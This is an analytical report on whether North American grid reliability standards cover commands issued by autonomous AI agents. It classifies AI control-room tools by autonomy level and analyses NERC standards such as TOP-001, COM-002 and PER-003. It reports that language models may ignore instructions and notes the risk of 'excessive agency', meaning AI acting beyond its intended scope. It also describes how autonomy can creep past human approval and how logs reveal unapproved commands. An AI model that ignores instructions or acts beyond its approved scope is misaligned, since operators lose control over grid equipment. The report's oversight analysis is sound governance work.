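# AI agents that issue grid commands: whether mandatory reliability standards cover them and what would have to change

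## Who commands the power grid, and what an AI agent changes

Companies run North America's high-voltage power grid under mandatory reliability standards. The standards cover how operators balance supply and demand, who may direct whom in an emergency, how control rooms communicate, and how companies protect their control computers. A command is a signal or message whose purpose or effect is to change the state or output of grid equipment. When the industry drafted the standards, commands came either from trained people or from fixed automatic schemes that engineers had approved in advance.

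An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses its own next steps towards a goal and can act through other systems. It fits neither description above. An agent connected to grid controls can choose and send commands too fast for a person to examine each one before it takes effect. Grid operators are already trying the technology. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, by the software vendor OATI, describes a panel at a 2026 engineering conference in Montreal where the California grid operator and a national laboratory shared their experience with it. Whether the standards cover an agent's commands depends on how the grid works and on how its rules became law.

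### Balance, second by second

Electricity is hard to store in bulk, so generators must produce it as customers use it. The system's frequency, normally 60 cycles a second (60 hertz), rises when generation exceeds demand and falls when generation runs short. Large swings can damage turbines.

The *Reliability Primer* (2024), a staff guide from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US regulator that approves and can order reliability standards, describes several layers of defence. The spinning mass of turbines resists any change of speed, which gives the other layers a brief time to act. Governors on the generators then adjust the force on the turbines within a fraction of a second. Automatic generation control, software that adjusts generators every few seconds from a central location, restores the balance. If frequency still falls very low, relays cut off blocks of customers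 to keep the rest of the grid running. The sudden loss of one large generator in Kentucky causes a frequency dip from Miami to Toronto, and the first responses are over before any operator could act. Machines have therefore long operated grid equipment without human approval, though their designers decided in advance what they would do.

Disturbances can also come from the demand side. A large data centre that disconnects without warning leaves too much generation running. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces the standards under FERC's oversight. It prepared an alert on large loads this year and gave grid companies until August 3 to report what they had done about those loads (NERC, 2026).

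Even when supply matches demand across the whole system, individual lines can exceed their limits. Alternating current spreads over every available path from generator to customer, so to relieve a heavily loaded line, the operator usually has to change where power enters or leaves the network. Operators also have to prepare for failures. Under the N-1 criterion, the system must be able to lose its most important generator or line at any moment without overloading what remains.

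Control room operators compare flows and voltages with their limits, study what the next failure would do, and adjust the system so that it would survive. After a failure, they must return the system to a secure state as soon as possible, and within 30 minutes at most. In the worst case, they disconnect customers to prevent an uncontrolled collapse. They communicate by telephone, radio and email, and over automated data links with their neighbours.

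### The four roles

NERC's rules attach duties to functions, and one company may perform several. Four of them matter most for commands.

The reliability coordinator has the widest view of the grid and the highest authority. FERC compares it to an air traffic controller and counts 13 in the Eastern interconnection, two in the Western and one in Texas. A balancing authority keeps generation and demand matched within a metered area, and the United States has about 101 of them. There are about 174 transmission operators, each responsible for its local part of the high-voltage network, where it operates the equipment or directs others to. A generator operator runs power plants and, increasingly, batteries.

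Authority runs down from the reliability coordinator, through the transmission operator and balancing authority, to the generator operators, the companies that run the plants. A company must be certified as capable of performing any of the first three functions before it may do so, while generator operators only have to register.

### How the standards became law

The rules were voluntary for almost forty years. The arrangement rested on peer pressure and mutual self-interest, according to *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025). Proposals for binding rules had circulated since 1997, but Congress passed none until after the blackout of August 14, 2003.

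That afternoon a generating plant near Cleveland tripped, and hot transmission lines sagged into overgrown trees. The control room's alarm system had failed. Operators spent an hour and a half trying to understand what was happening while one line after another went out of service. The failure then cascaded through eight states and into Canada, affecting about 50 million people. Investigators found that companies had violated NERC's voluntary standards and that this had contributed directly to the blackout. The causes came to be summarized as "trees, tools, and training". Tools and training both concern what operators could see and knew how to do, and the mandatory standards grew out of that diagnosis.

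Under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, added by the Energy Policy Act of 2005, FERC certifies one independent organisation to write and enforce reliability standards. It chose NERC in 2006. Teams of industry experts draft each standard for NERC, which then puts it to a ballot that needs a quorum of 75 percent of the voting pool and a two-thirds weighted majority. If NERC's board adopts the text, it goes to FERC, which may approve it or send it back but may not rewrite it. FERC can also order NERC to produce a standard on a specific matter, which is how work on a new risk usually starts. The process typically takes a year or longer.

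FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) came at the end of one such cycle. FERC had directed NERC to write standards, in three batches, for solar, wind and battery plants, which connect to the grid through power electronics. Definitions go through the same process. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* approved 11 revised security standards, along with four new and 18 modified entries in NERC's glossary. A glossary definition can therefore determine a company's legal duties, and the company cannot simply reinterpret it when its technology changes.

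The U.S. Code requires all users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system to "comply with reliability standards that take effect under this section". NERC registers each company under the functions it performs, and each standard names the functions to which it applies, so in practice the register determines which standards a company must follow. More than 1,800 companies, known as registered entities, were on the register in April 2024, according to NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, a filing with the Department of Energy. Most of the standards apply to the bulk electric system, which is broadly the network at 100 kilovolts and above and the larger generators. The law excludes local distribution, so the standards do not cover some equipment that an agent could command. FERC's maximum penalty in 2025 was $1,584,648 per violation per day, according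 to First and Faugust.

NERC has about 117 standards in 14 families. Seven families bear on commands from an AI agent:

- **TOP (transmission operations)** keeps the network within safe limits and gives transmission operators authority to act or to direct others.
- **IRO (interconnection reliability operations)** sets out the duties and powers of reliability coordinators.
- **BAL (balancing)** governs the real-time match between generation and demand.
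- **COM (communications)** requires working channels between control rooms, and has the recipient of a directive repeat it back for confirmation.
- **PER (personnel)** covers the training and credentials of the people who operate the system.
- **PRC (protection and control)** covers the automatic equipment that detects faults and isolates them.
- **CIP (critical infrastructure protection)** covers cyber and physical security.

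### The authority question

Whether these standards "cover" an AI agent is the authority question, which has three parts: who may issue a command, who must obey it, and who is accountable for it.

When a human operator issues a command, there is little reason to treat authority, the duty to act and accountability as separate questions. For example, a trained person at a certified transmission operator telephones a power plant and orders a change. The TOP standards give the caller's company the authority to direct others, and the plant's operator has a duty to act. If the order was a bad one, NERC knows which company to investigate.

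Software can separate liability for a command from the authority to give it and from whether equipment carries it out. A company might be fully liable for what its agent does even though no standard gives the agent's message the force of an order. A plant's control system might also carry out a message that the plant's owner had no duty to obey. Section 215 addresses liability most directly, placing the duty to comply and the penalties on users, owners and operators. It leaves the individual standards to determine who may give an order and who must follow it.

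### A battery ordered in four seconds

Suppose a transmission operator has given an AI agent access to its network data and to a link through which it can send commands to power plants. The agent finds that if one line failed, its power would shift to a second line and overload it. Another company owns a 150-megawatt (MW) battery nearby, which is discharging 100 MW into the network on the side that feeds the second line. Within four seconds of finding the problem, and without a person's approval, the agent orders the battery to stop discharging and to charge at 50 MW.

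The order may be sound engineering. It takes 150 MW off the sending side of the threatened line, a precaution of the kind the N-1 criterion calls for. But it also removes 150 MW from the balancing authority's supply in one step, and other generators have to make that up. If the agent was working from an outdated measurement, it has disturbed the system to fix a problem that did not exist.

No line had failed when the agent acted. If a line had failed, the operators would have had up to 30 minutes to make the system secure again, so the four seconds reflect the software's speed more than any deadline in the standards.

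Both companies in the example are registered entities, the first as a transmission operator and the second as a generator operator. This assumption is realistic for a battery of this size because NERC has extended its register to inverter-based plants as small as 20 megavolt-amperes (roughly 20 MW) that connect at 60 kilovolts or more. NERC's *Petition for Approval of Revised GO and GOP Definitions* gave May 2026 as the deadline for these smaller plants to register and comply.

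### Two readings of the same rules

On one view, the example raises no new legal problem because the standards bind the company whatever tool it uses. The statute refers to "users, owners and operators" and makes no exception for those who operate by software. Under FERC's guidance on delegation, a registered entity may hand a task to a third party but remains responsible for compliance. It would be odd if a company that cannot shed a duty by hiring a contractor could shed it by installing a program. The grid has also long relied on governors, relays and automatic generation control, and nobody thinks a company escapes the standards when a relay opens a breaker.

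Dziho (2026) gives similar advice in *Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation for Texas RE, one of the six regional bodies that enforce the standards for NERC. It advises companies to fit AI into the existing NERC and CIP frameworks. This only partly supports the first view, because the presentation also calls AI a tool and not a replacement for operators. In its workflow, an operator reviews the model's output before anyone makes a decision, whereas the agent in the battery example acts without that review.

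The opposing view is that the operating standards presuppose a human commander. They require trained and credentialed personnel, and they require the recipient of a directive to repeat it back to the person who gave it. NERC's glossary also ties real-time commands to operating personnel, though its wording needs close reading. Someone who holds this view can accept that the standards bind the company but still question what they require it to do. A duty to train operators does not obviously apply to a program, and a duty to confirm a spoken order does not specify how to confirm a data message. Under FERC's own test, a good standard is clear about what it requires and who must comply, which makes it awkward to stretch a rule about people to cover software.

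A commentator on Energy Central notes that nearly all the CIP standards predate generative AI and do not address it, but that this does not leave a utility free to use AI wherever it likes. The operating standards do not address AI either, and one could read that omission as permission, as a prohibition, or as a sign that nobody had considered the case.

If the agent's order pushes a line past its limit, both sides can agree that the transmission operator has a violation to answer for, because its duty to stay within limits does not depend on how it came to exceed them. They disagree about the status of the order itself, which matters most to the battery's operator. On the first view, the battery's operator has received an instruction from a company entitled to give one, and it may be in breach if it refuses. On the second, it has received a data signal with no standing under the standards,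 which it could ignore without penalty. If it complied with the signal and something went wrong, it might find it hard to show that it was acting on anyone's orders.

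## What AI systems do in control rooms today, and how to classify one

Judging whether the standards cover an AI agent requires knowing what the agent can do to grid equipment. Tracing the route from the model's output to the equipment shows this more reliably than the product's name does, because vendors use "agent" and "autonomous" both for software that writes reports and for software that switches lines.

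### From model output to moving equipment

An AI model takes in data and produces an output, such as a forecast, text or a request to run another program. Before that output can move equipment, other software has to turn it into a command and pass it to the control system that operators use to run the grid. The control system then sends a signal to a controller at a substation or power plant, which opens a breaker or changes a generator's output. Along the way, a person may have to approve the command, or a program may block it if it falls outside fixed limits.

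Language models use other software through "tools", which are functions the model can call by name. What a call does depends on what the tool connects to. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes AI agents linked to a grid simulator at RTE, the company that runs France's transmission network. The link offers 34 tools, 16 of which inspect, modify or manage parts of the network. An agent that uses one of these to disconnect a line changes only the simulation. If an engineer connected a similar tool to the live control system, the same call could open a real breaker, with no change to the model.

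An investigator can therefore start at the equipment and work backwards, first listing every account and data link that can send it a command, then finding the programs that use them and checking whether any take input from an AI model. This also identifies indirect control. A demand forecast on a screen only informs people, but if dispatch software reads it automatically, the forecast can change what power plants produce without anyone acting on it.

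### Four levels

The table sorts AI systems into four levels by what a person has to do before a command takes effect, because that matters most for the authority question. The last column shows the nearest of three modes that NERC set out in a November 2024 white paper.

| Level | What the system does | What a person does | NERC's mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advises, through forecasts, alerts or suggestions | Decides what to do and issues any command | Decision support |
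| 2 | Proposes a complete command | Approves or rejects it before it takes effect | Co-pilot |
| 3 | Acts alone inside preset limits | Sets the limits in advance | Active control |
| 4 | Acts alone on conditions it judges for itself | Gives it a goal and access | Active control |

The 150 MW battery from the earlier example could appear at any of these levels. At level 1, the software warns the operator that losing one line would overload another, and the operator works out a remedy. At level 2, the software drafts the order for the battery to stop discharging and start charging, and the operator must approve it before it takes effect.

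At level 3, the system may act without approval within an operating envelope, a set of limits engineers have written on equipment, size, rate and conditions. The envelope might allow the software to cut the battery's output by up to 50 MW whenever a standard study shows that overload. At level 4, the agent decides whether the network is at risk and which plant should respond. The agent in the earlier example was at level 4 because nobody had specified in advance what would justify an order to that battery.

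Levels 3 and 4 are the hardest to tell apart. A practical test is whether an engineer who knows the measurements and the written limits could say beforehand if the system was allowed to act. An agent that decides for itself when to act is at level 4 even if it can move no more than 50 MW, although that cap reduces the harm it can do.

One product can work at several levels, so each function needs its own classification. The level should reflect what the system's connections allow it to do, even if its instructions tell it to do less. OATI reports that Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory warned at the Montreal panel that language models may ignore instructions. A prompt telling an agent to ask before acting is therefore a weaker safeguard than a control system that rejects any command without an operator's approval.

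### What NERC's white paper settled

NERC's three modes are still useful terms, but they group levels 3 and 4 together. The difference matters because a regulator can examine a written envelope before a system goes into service, but has much less to examine if the system sets its own criteria for acting.

The paper covered only narrow AI, meaning systems built for a single kind of task, and not general-purpose agents. It said the operator should have final input. In a survey it reported, 47 people scored a list of possible uses from 0 to 5. Generating switching orders, the step-by-step instructions for opening and closing equipment, came last with a mean of 1.08. This use need not go beyond level 2, because a person can still check and carry out an order that software has drafted. The survey covered a small sample of the industry, and opinion may have changed since 2024.

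The paper is not binding because it did not go through the ballot and FERC approval that give a standard legal force. A company that runs an agent without final operator input does not violate a standard simply by departing from the paper, and following the paper does not protect a company that breaches a standard.

### Tools that advise or propose

Most of the AI that North American grid operators have described since then is at level 1. CAISO, the California grid operator, uses AI agents to review requests to take generators and lines out of service. The software was still in development in February 2026, according to DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last* (2026), a listing for an OATI-sponsored conference session. It was in production by the time of the Montreal panel.

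CAISO is also the reliability coordinator for much of the western United States. Each day it receives more than 500 new requests for generation outages and 200 for transmission outages, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of staff time for each day of outages. OATI reports that the agents analyse more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night. They compare the requests with past outages and flag anomalies. Another agent monitors critical outages and alerts staff as conditions change.

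OATI calls some of these agents "autonomous" because an event can start them without a person's request. They still produce analysis and alerts, and CAISO's reviewers keep final authority. No agent in this account sends commands to equipment. OATI sells the software, so its speed figures deserve some caution.

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, was using machine-learning forecasts by August 2025. According to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), they estimate how much charge the system's batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will use, from two hours to a week ahead. The forecasts are level 1 because staff read them in a web-based analysis tool. ERCOT listed language models only as a potential use, in which they might recommend emergency actions, such as disconnecting customers, and the operator would decide whether to take them.

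PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, had studied something closer to level 2 by late 2024. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for planning which customers to disconnect when several parts of the network are in trouble at once. The work was prompted by a 2022 storm that left 16 transmission outages, while PJM's existing tools were designed for one failure and one constraint at a time. The method passed its tests, but an internal discussion at PJM suggested that an operator would still have to verify each plan before sending it to a transmission owner.

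PJM also tried using a model to read outage tickets and identify when a company was about to energize new equipment, but decided to leave that check to human judgement. This was partly because companies wrote their tickets differently, and preparing the text for the model took too much work. The decision is therefore weak evidence that PJM objected to automating the check in principle.

National laboratories have built tools that come closer to controlling the grid. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) presents two from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US Department of Energy laboratory. One, eGridGPT, combines a language model with grid simulations to give operators recommendations, so it is at level 1. The other analyses alarms and asks the operator yes-or-no questions, such as whether to restart a data link, rerun a power flow study or redispatch automatic generation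 control ("Redispatch AGC? Y/N").

The question about AGC belongs at level 2, and the operator presses the key. All three questions have the same form, but they carry very different risks. Rerunning a study uses computing time, whereas a redispatch changes the output of power plants. Kroposki says the laboratory's next step is to fully automate the orchestration of eGridGPT and its simulations. That would automate the studies but not necessarily control. His list of future control-room functions goes further and includes automation "especially in emergency condition".

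RTE's agents also seek approval from a person. A planning agent breaks a request into steps, and other agents run the simulations after an expert approves the plan. The expert must also approve the move to each new phase of the study. This resembles level 2, but the approvals concern simulations, so the system is at level 1 in relation to the grid itself. Picault and Goubet report that an agent completed a multi-step N-1 study on standard test networks and on RTE networks of realistic size. They want explicit human approval for any critical action and cite the European Union's AI Act as one reason.

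A local company of State Grid, China's largest grid operator, uses an assistant called Qihang to help run its distribution network. China Daily (2025) reports that the dispatcher on duty in Jiaxing handled a tripping fault with Qihang's help hours after a typhoon made landfall in July 2025. The company calls Qihang a "virtual chief dispatcher", but the newspaper describes its function as auxiliary decision-making. Because Qihang assisted a dispatcher who handled the fault, it belongs at level 1, or at level 2 if it drafts complete commands for approval.

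### Systems that send their own commands

Automated dispatch is already common among small resources on local networks. *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a guide for utilities from Idaho National Laboratory, rates AI management of distributed energy resources, such as customers' solar panels, batteries and vehicle chargers, as "Ready Now". This means that commercial products are in wide use. The platforms can coordinate thousands of devices and dispatch them automatically to keep the network within its constraints. Where the utility has set those constraints and the conditions for acting on them, this is level 3, and nobody approves the individual commands.

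The same guide rates autonomous grid control as "Future State", a category for ideas that are mainly conceptual or in early research, with no significant operational use. That rating looks cautious given a recent Chinese pilot. On June 12, 2026, solar output in Xinchang County, Zhejiang Province, rose so high that power began flowing backwards through the local network. An AI dispatch agent issued commands to halt hydropower units and changed the operating mode of two 35-kilovolt lines and three 10-kilovolt lines, according to Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026). The system uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and error.

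Xinhua describes the response as instant and the line changes as automatic. That wording suggests level 3 or 4, though someone may have approved the commands. Classifying the system exactly would require State Grid's written limits and its command log. The agent was at level 3 if engineers had specified the reverse flow and the permitted responses in advance, and at level 4 if it had learned for itself when to halt the hydropower units.

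In this pilot, a grid company let an AI agent command both generators and lines, but one pilot in one county does not show that such systems are ready for wide use. The lines were well below 100 kilovolts, so a similar American installation would probably fall outside the bulk electric system.

China's virtual power plants, programs that coordinate many customers' equipment to serve the grid like a power station, are harder to classify. Dialogue Earth, citing Chinese state media, reports that AI in several provinces predicts demand, dispatches power and steers customers away from peak hours. In Shanghai, a virtual power plant sent a manufacturer an instruction to reduce consumption after receiving a forecast of a cold snap. If the factory's staff then turned down the machines, a person still carried out the instruction. If the instruction went straight to the factory's controls, the system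 was at level 3 or 4.

With some systems, a person approves a goal instead of a command. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) describes a factory manager who typed an instruction to put production first the next afternoon and charge the batteries while power was cheap in the morning. Within seconds the software produced a full schedule. If the manager checks the schedule before it runs, the system is at level 2. If the schedule runs unchecked, the manager has approved only the goal, and the software has chosen every command. This software manages a customer's energy use, not a control room, but a grid operator could instruct an agent the same way.

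### How a system moves up a level

A system can move up without anyone deciding that it should, most simply when approval becomes a habit. Kroposki says his laboratory's tools should help with loads such as 1,000 alarms an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. If only one alarm in ten led to a yes-or-no question, the operator would still have to answer one every 36 seconds. An operator who has found hundreds of proposals sound may start approving them without checking, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

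The system would still be at level 2 on paper, but in practice it could be at level 4. A level 2 system may have no operating envelope because its designers relied on the operator to catch bad commands. Once the operator stops checking, there may be no other limit on what the system can do. A level 3 system would still have its written limits.

Other changes are technical, and each may look minor when someone makes it:

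- **Write access.** An engineer gives an advisory tool permission to enter data in the control system, perhaps to save operators from retyping. If the permission also covers commands, the tool can now act.
- **Time-outs.** A proposal that used to wait for an answer now goes ahead if nobody objects within, say, 30 seconds. The operator has gone from approving commands to vetoing them.
- **Bundled approval.** One click used to release one command and now releases a whole plan, including steps that the agent may revise along the way.
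- **Automatic use of outputs.** A forecast or risk score that people used to read now feeds dispatch software directly.
- **Looser conditions.** Staff widen an envelope after months without trouble, or replace a specific trigger with a general one such as "when needed for reliability".

A new model version can have a similar effect even if every permission stays the same. A level 4 agent uses its model to decide when to act, so replacing the model can change which events lead to a command. The operator may see the same screen and have no sign of the change.

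Commercial plans make some of these changes more likely. OATI expects that within a year the industry will move from single models to coordinated groups of agents, and from pilots to production. More agents usually means more connections to other software, and an investigator has to check whether each connection can write as well as read.

### What to inspect

The strongest evidence is in the control system's log. An investigator can take every command over a sample period, identify the account that sent it, and look for a matching approval by a named person. A command from the AI system's account with no matching approval means that the AI system acted alone, however its manual describes it. This check fails if the AI system sends commands under an operator's login, because the log will attribute them to the operator.

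Approval records can reveal whether operators are approving proposals out of habit. The records should show how long each proposal stayed on the screen and whether the operator accepted, changed or rejected it. A very high acceptance rate proves little by itself, since the proposals may have been good. Operators approving faster than anyone could read the supporting evidence, or taking no longer over a major redispatch than over a routine restart, is more worrying. A company can test for habitual approval in its training simulator by inserting wrong proposals and counting how many the operators approve.

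The inspection should also cover which tools the agent can use and what each one can change. For RTE's design, Picault and Goubet want the available tools to depend on the user's role, so that staff who operate the grid cannot use tools meant for planners who alter the network model. They also want audit logs built into the system. A regulator could ask for a similar separation between tools that read grid data and tools that send commands, and have the company demonstrate in a test environment that the control system blocks a forbidden command.

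For the written record, utilities can answer a set of questions from Jones and colleagues before deployment. The questions cover which decisions the AI will make, which remain with human operators, and when the system should stop and alert someone. They also cover who can shut it down, who must approve changes to it, and whether operators can take control without restarting it. Jones and colleagues list "excessive agency", in which an AI system makes decisions beyond its intended scope, as one of the security risks.

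The answers describe what a utility intends, so they need checking against the logs. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the exercise periodically, for example once a year. But an engineer can change a permission or a time-out in an afternoon, so a yearly review could leave a system wrongly classified for months. The utility would catch more of these errors if it also reclassified the system whenever someone added a tool, changed an account's permissions, widened a limit or installed a new model.

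## Whether the operating standards recognise a command issued by software

Once an investigator has established that an agent can send commands without approval, the next step is to determine how the operating standards treat those commands. The five most directly relevant standards are TOP-001 and IRO-001, which cover who must act and who must obey; COM-002, which covers giving and receiving orders; and PER-003 and PER-005, which cover certifying and training staff.

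The last number in a standard's name is its version. The versions in force are TOP-001-6, IRO-001-4, COM-002-4, PER-003-2 and PER-005-2. *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026), a presentation for Texas RE, lists the standards due to take effect after August 27, 2026, and none replaces any of these five. The TOP and IRO changes it lists affect TOP-003 and IRO-010, which cover the data companies must supply to grid operators.

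### What counts as an Operating Instruction

The duty to obey an order depends on the defined term Operating Instruction. NERC's *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation for Approval* (2015) defines it as "a command by operating personnel responsible for the Real-time operation" of the bulk electric system. The command must aim to "change or preserve the state, status, output, or input" of some part of that system. A discussion of possible solutions to a problem does not count.

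The battery order meets most of this definition because it is a command, concerns real-time operation, and would change a plant's output. The battery must also be part of the bulk electric system. Certrec's *NERC Terminology Glossary*, a compliance firm's copy of NERC's definitions, gives the threshold for plants made up of many small units as 75 megavolt-amperes in total, with a connection at 100 kilovolts or more. A 150 MW battery connected at 138 kilovolts would qualify, and the examples below assume that voltage.

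If the battery connected at 69 kilovolts, its operator would still have to register, because the registration threshold is 60 kilovolts. But the battery would normally lie outside the bulk electric system, so even an order telephoned by a person might not meet the definition.

The remaining condition is that the command comes from "operating personnel". NERC capitalises the terms its glossary defines and leaves these two words in lower case, so they should carry their ordinary meaning of people who operate the system for the company. Related definitions support this reading. A System Operator is "an individual" in a control center who operates or directs the operation of the bulk electric system in real time. A Control Center consists of facilities "hosting operating personnel" who monitor and control the system, along with the associated data centers.

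NERC's glossary defines an Operating Instruction by reference to people, whereas its entry for automatic generation control describes "a process". The drafters evidently knew how to define an automatic function when they wanted to.

### The duty to act and the duty to obey

Under requirement R1 of NERC's *Transmission Operations* (TOP-001-6), each transmission operator must maintain the reliability of its area "via its own actions or by issuing Operating Instructions". R2 places the same duty on each balancing authority. A company takes its own action when it opens its own breaker, and issues an Operating Instruction when it tells a power plant to reduce output. Only the second case involves the definition of Operating Instruction, which refers to personnel.

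R3 requires balancing authorities, generator operators and distribution providers (the companies that deliver power to customers) to comply with each Operating Instruction from their transmission operator. R5 requires transmission operators, generator operators and distribution providers to comply with each Operating Instruction from their balancing authority. A transmission operator and a balancing authority can therefore give each other binding orders. In the battery example, the balancing authority could lawfully tell the battery to resume discharging a moment after the transmission operator told it to charge.

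A recipient may refuse an instruction only if it cannot physically carry it out, or if doing so would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. The owner of a full battery, for example, can refuse an instruction to charge it. An owner cannot refuse merely because it would lose money or because its staff suspect a mistake, unless it can point to a requirement that the instruction would violate. NERC expects a company that relies on such a requirement to produce a copy of it. A recipient that cannot comply must tell the company that gave the instruction.

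These duties apply in ordinary conditions as well as emergencies. NERC's *Proposed Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2015) explains that "Operating Instruction" replaced the earlier term "Reliability Directive" after FERC objected to making directives mandatory only in emergencies. The change matters for AI agents because they can look for small problems continuously and correct them early. The agent in the battery example acted before any line had failed. If its order was an Operating Instruction, the battery's operator could not cite the lack of an emergency as a reason to refuse it.

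IRO-001-4 repeats this structure one level up. A reliability coordinator must act "via direct actions or by issuing Operating Instructions", and transmission operators, balancing authorities, generator operators and distribution providers must comply, with the same exceptions. Failure to comply without a valid exception falls into the most severe of the standard's four grades of violation. If an agent disrupts flows in a neighbouring area, the coordinator can order the transmission operator to reverse the agent's actions, and the operator must do so, whatever the status of the agent's original commands.

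Several duties in TOP-001 apply to the company however a command came about. R12 covers the most serious operating limits, those whose breach could start cascading outages. The transmission operator may not exceed such a limit for longer than its set time, which can be at most 30 minutes. R13 requires the operator to ensure that present and potential conditions are assessed at least every 30 minutes. NERC's definition of that assessment allows internal systems or outside services, so software can do much of this work without raising any question about personnel.

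R14 is harder to meet with an agent that improvises. When monitoring or an assessment shows that the system has exceeded an operating limit, the company must start its Operating Plan, a document that sets out activities for dealing with the problem. An agent that uses a remedy outside the plan may relieve the line but leave the company unable to show that it followed R14. NERC accepts the settings of automatically switched equipment as evidence that a company carried out its plan, but this helps a level 3 system, which has written limits, more than a level 4 agent.

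The agent may count as control equipment. R9 requires a company to notify its reliability coordinator and affected neighbours of planned outages of control equipment and monitoring capabilities, and of unplanned outages lasting 30 minutes or more. A utility that relies on an agent to relieve overloads would probably have to report the agent's outages on the same terms.

### Staffing, training and repeat-back

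PER-003, NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* standard, requires companies to fill their real-time operating positions with certified System Operators. A footnote says that "non-NERC certified personnel", such as trainees, who perform any reliability-related task of such a position must work under the direct supervision of a certified System Operator stationed there. The certified operator keeps "ultimate responsibility" for the performance of those tasks.

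Whether the footnote in PER-003 covers an agent depends on whether the agent counts as uncertified personnel or as equipment. If it counts as personnel, it needs direct supervision, and a company whose agent sends commands faster than the supervisor can follow is probably in breach. If it counts as equipment, the supervision rule does not apply. The company must still staff the position with a certified person, but PER-003 does not specify how much of the work that person must do. A company could keep a certified operator at the desk, let an agent issue most of the commands, and argue that it had complied.

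The second interpretation fits the word "personnel" better. The operator's presence still matters under it, because ultimate responsibility covers "the reliability-related tasks", not only those that people perform. An operator who is responsible for a task needs some means of controlling how the agent performs it. A company that removed everyone from the control room would have a harder case to make, because nobody would hold the responsibility that the footnote assigns.

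NERC's PER-005, *Operations Personnel Training*, has a different weakness. R1 requires reliability coordinators, balancing authorities and transmission operators to use a systematic approach to training their System Operators. Each starts by listing its own real-time reliability-related tasks, using a method it defines and documents.

Suppose relieving overloads is on the list and the company then gives that work to an agent. The task is still related to reliability, so there is a good argument for keeping it on the list and continuing to train operators in it. But a company that reads the list as a record of what its people currently do might remove the task. Its operators would then lose practice in work they would have to take back when the agent failed. Since R1 lets each company define its method for making the list, an auditor should ask whether the list includes tasks that software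 has taken over.

COM-002's repeat-back rule for spoken instructions lets the caller catch a misheard number or the wrong breaker. A data link between two computers can prevent the equivalent of mishearing by checking that a message arrived intact. But that check does not replace the opportunity a telephone call gives the person at the plant to ask whether the caller really means to take 150 MW off the system.

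### Why the express grant of authority disappeared

An older standard, PER-001 (*Operating Personnel Responsibility and Authority*), required companies to give their operating personnel the authority to act in real time. A company would have had difficulty meeting that requirement if its operators could not override an AI agent.

PER-001 was retired in a general rewrite of the operating standards. In March 2015, NERC asked FERC to retire it and 18 other standards and approve nine in their place. A panel of five industry experts had pointed out that the old TOP-001 only implied a duty to act. The new R1 and R2 made the duty explicit and placed it on the company.

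NERC's *Project 2014-03* (2014), a draft document that matches old requirements with their replacements, shows the drafting team's view of express authority most clearly. The previous version of IRO-001 had given reliability coordinators "clear decision-making authority". The team saw no need to keep that clause because, in its view, authority is "inherent" in a requirement to act or to direct others to act. The same reasoning would explain the removal of PER-001. A company required to act to protect the grid must have the authority to do so, and it can pass that authority to its staff.

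The team also removed a rule requiring certified personnel to carry out any task that a reliability coordinator delegated to another company. It reasoned that the rule was unnecessary because the coordinator remained responsible for any task it delegated.

FERC's *Transmission Operations Reliability Standards and Interconnection Reliability Operations and Coordination Reliability Standards* (Order No. 817) approved the new package in November 2015. FERC had sought clarifying comments on four matters, none of which concerned the difference between a person's order and a machine's. They were how companies identify the most serious limits, the monitoring of equipment outside the bulk electric system, the removal of one class of company from TOP-001, and data exchange.

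The rewrite moved the main duty from the individual operator to the company, for reasons unrelated to AI. This made it easier to argue that an AI agent can act for the company. The rewrite also removed the text that would most clearly have protected an operator's authority over the agent.

The one express grant of authority to individuals that remains in TOP-001 is in R16 and R17, which require companies to give their System Operators the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of control equipment and monitoring capabilities. If an agent counts as control equipment or a monitoring capability, a System Operator must have the authority to approve taking it out of service for an update. That authority is narrower than a right to overrule the agent during an event.

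### Official guidance on electronic orders

The closest thing to an official explanation of "command" is NERC's 2015 statement to FERC that the word deliberately leaves open whether an instruction is oral or written. COM-002 specifies "oral" or "written" where a protocol applies to one form, while in the TOP and IRO standards the term covers both. The evidence TOP-001 accepts includes electronic communications as well as operator logs and voice recordings.

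An operator can therefore issue a valid instruction by typing it. This explanation does not cover an order that no operator wrote or approved, because it clarifies only the meaning of "command" and does not change the phrase "by operating personnel".

Texas RE's advice to fit AI into the existing framework assumes that an operator reviews the output, so it does not resolve the harder case either. No project on Coyne's August 2026 list of drafts open for comment or ballot mentions AI or automated commands in its title. The list includes a project on computational loads, which FERC ordered in July with a December 31 deadline. That project concerns the electricity that computers use, which is a separate issue from agents controlling the grid.

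### The battery order, four ways

The result in the battery example depends on how the order reaches the equipment. The first three cases below use the original order to the battery. In the fourth, the agent opens one of the transmission operator's own breakers to redirect the flow.

The table refers to the two readings introduced at the start by name. Under the company reading, an agent's act is the act of the company that runs it. Under the human-commander reading, an order binds its recipient only if a person issued it.

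| Route | Does the sender have authority? | Must the recipient obey? | Which protocol applies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent advises, operator telephones the plant | Yes | Yes, unless an exception applies | Repeat-back under COM-002 |
| Operator approves on screen, software sends the order | Yes | Yes, unless an exception applies | COM-002's rules for written instructions, without spoken repeat-back |
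| Agent signals the battery without approval | Yes on the company reading, doubtful on the other | Yes on the company reading, no on the other | None that clearly fits |
| Agent opens the company's own breaker | Yes, as the company's own action, but the staffing rule may limit it | No other company receives an order | None between companies |

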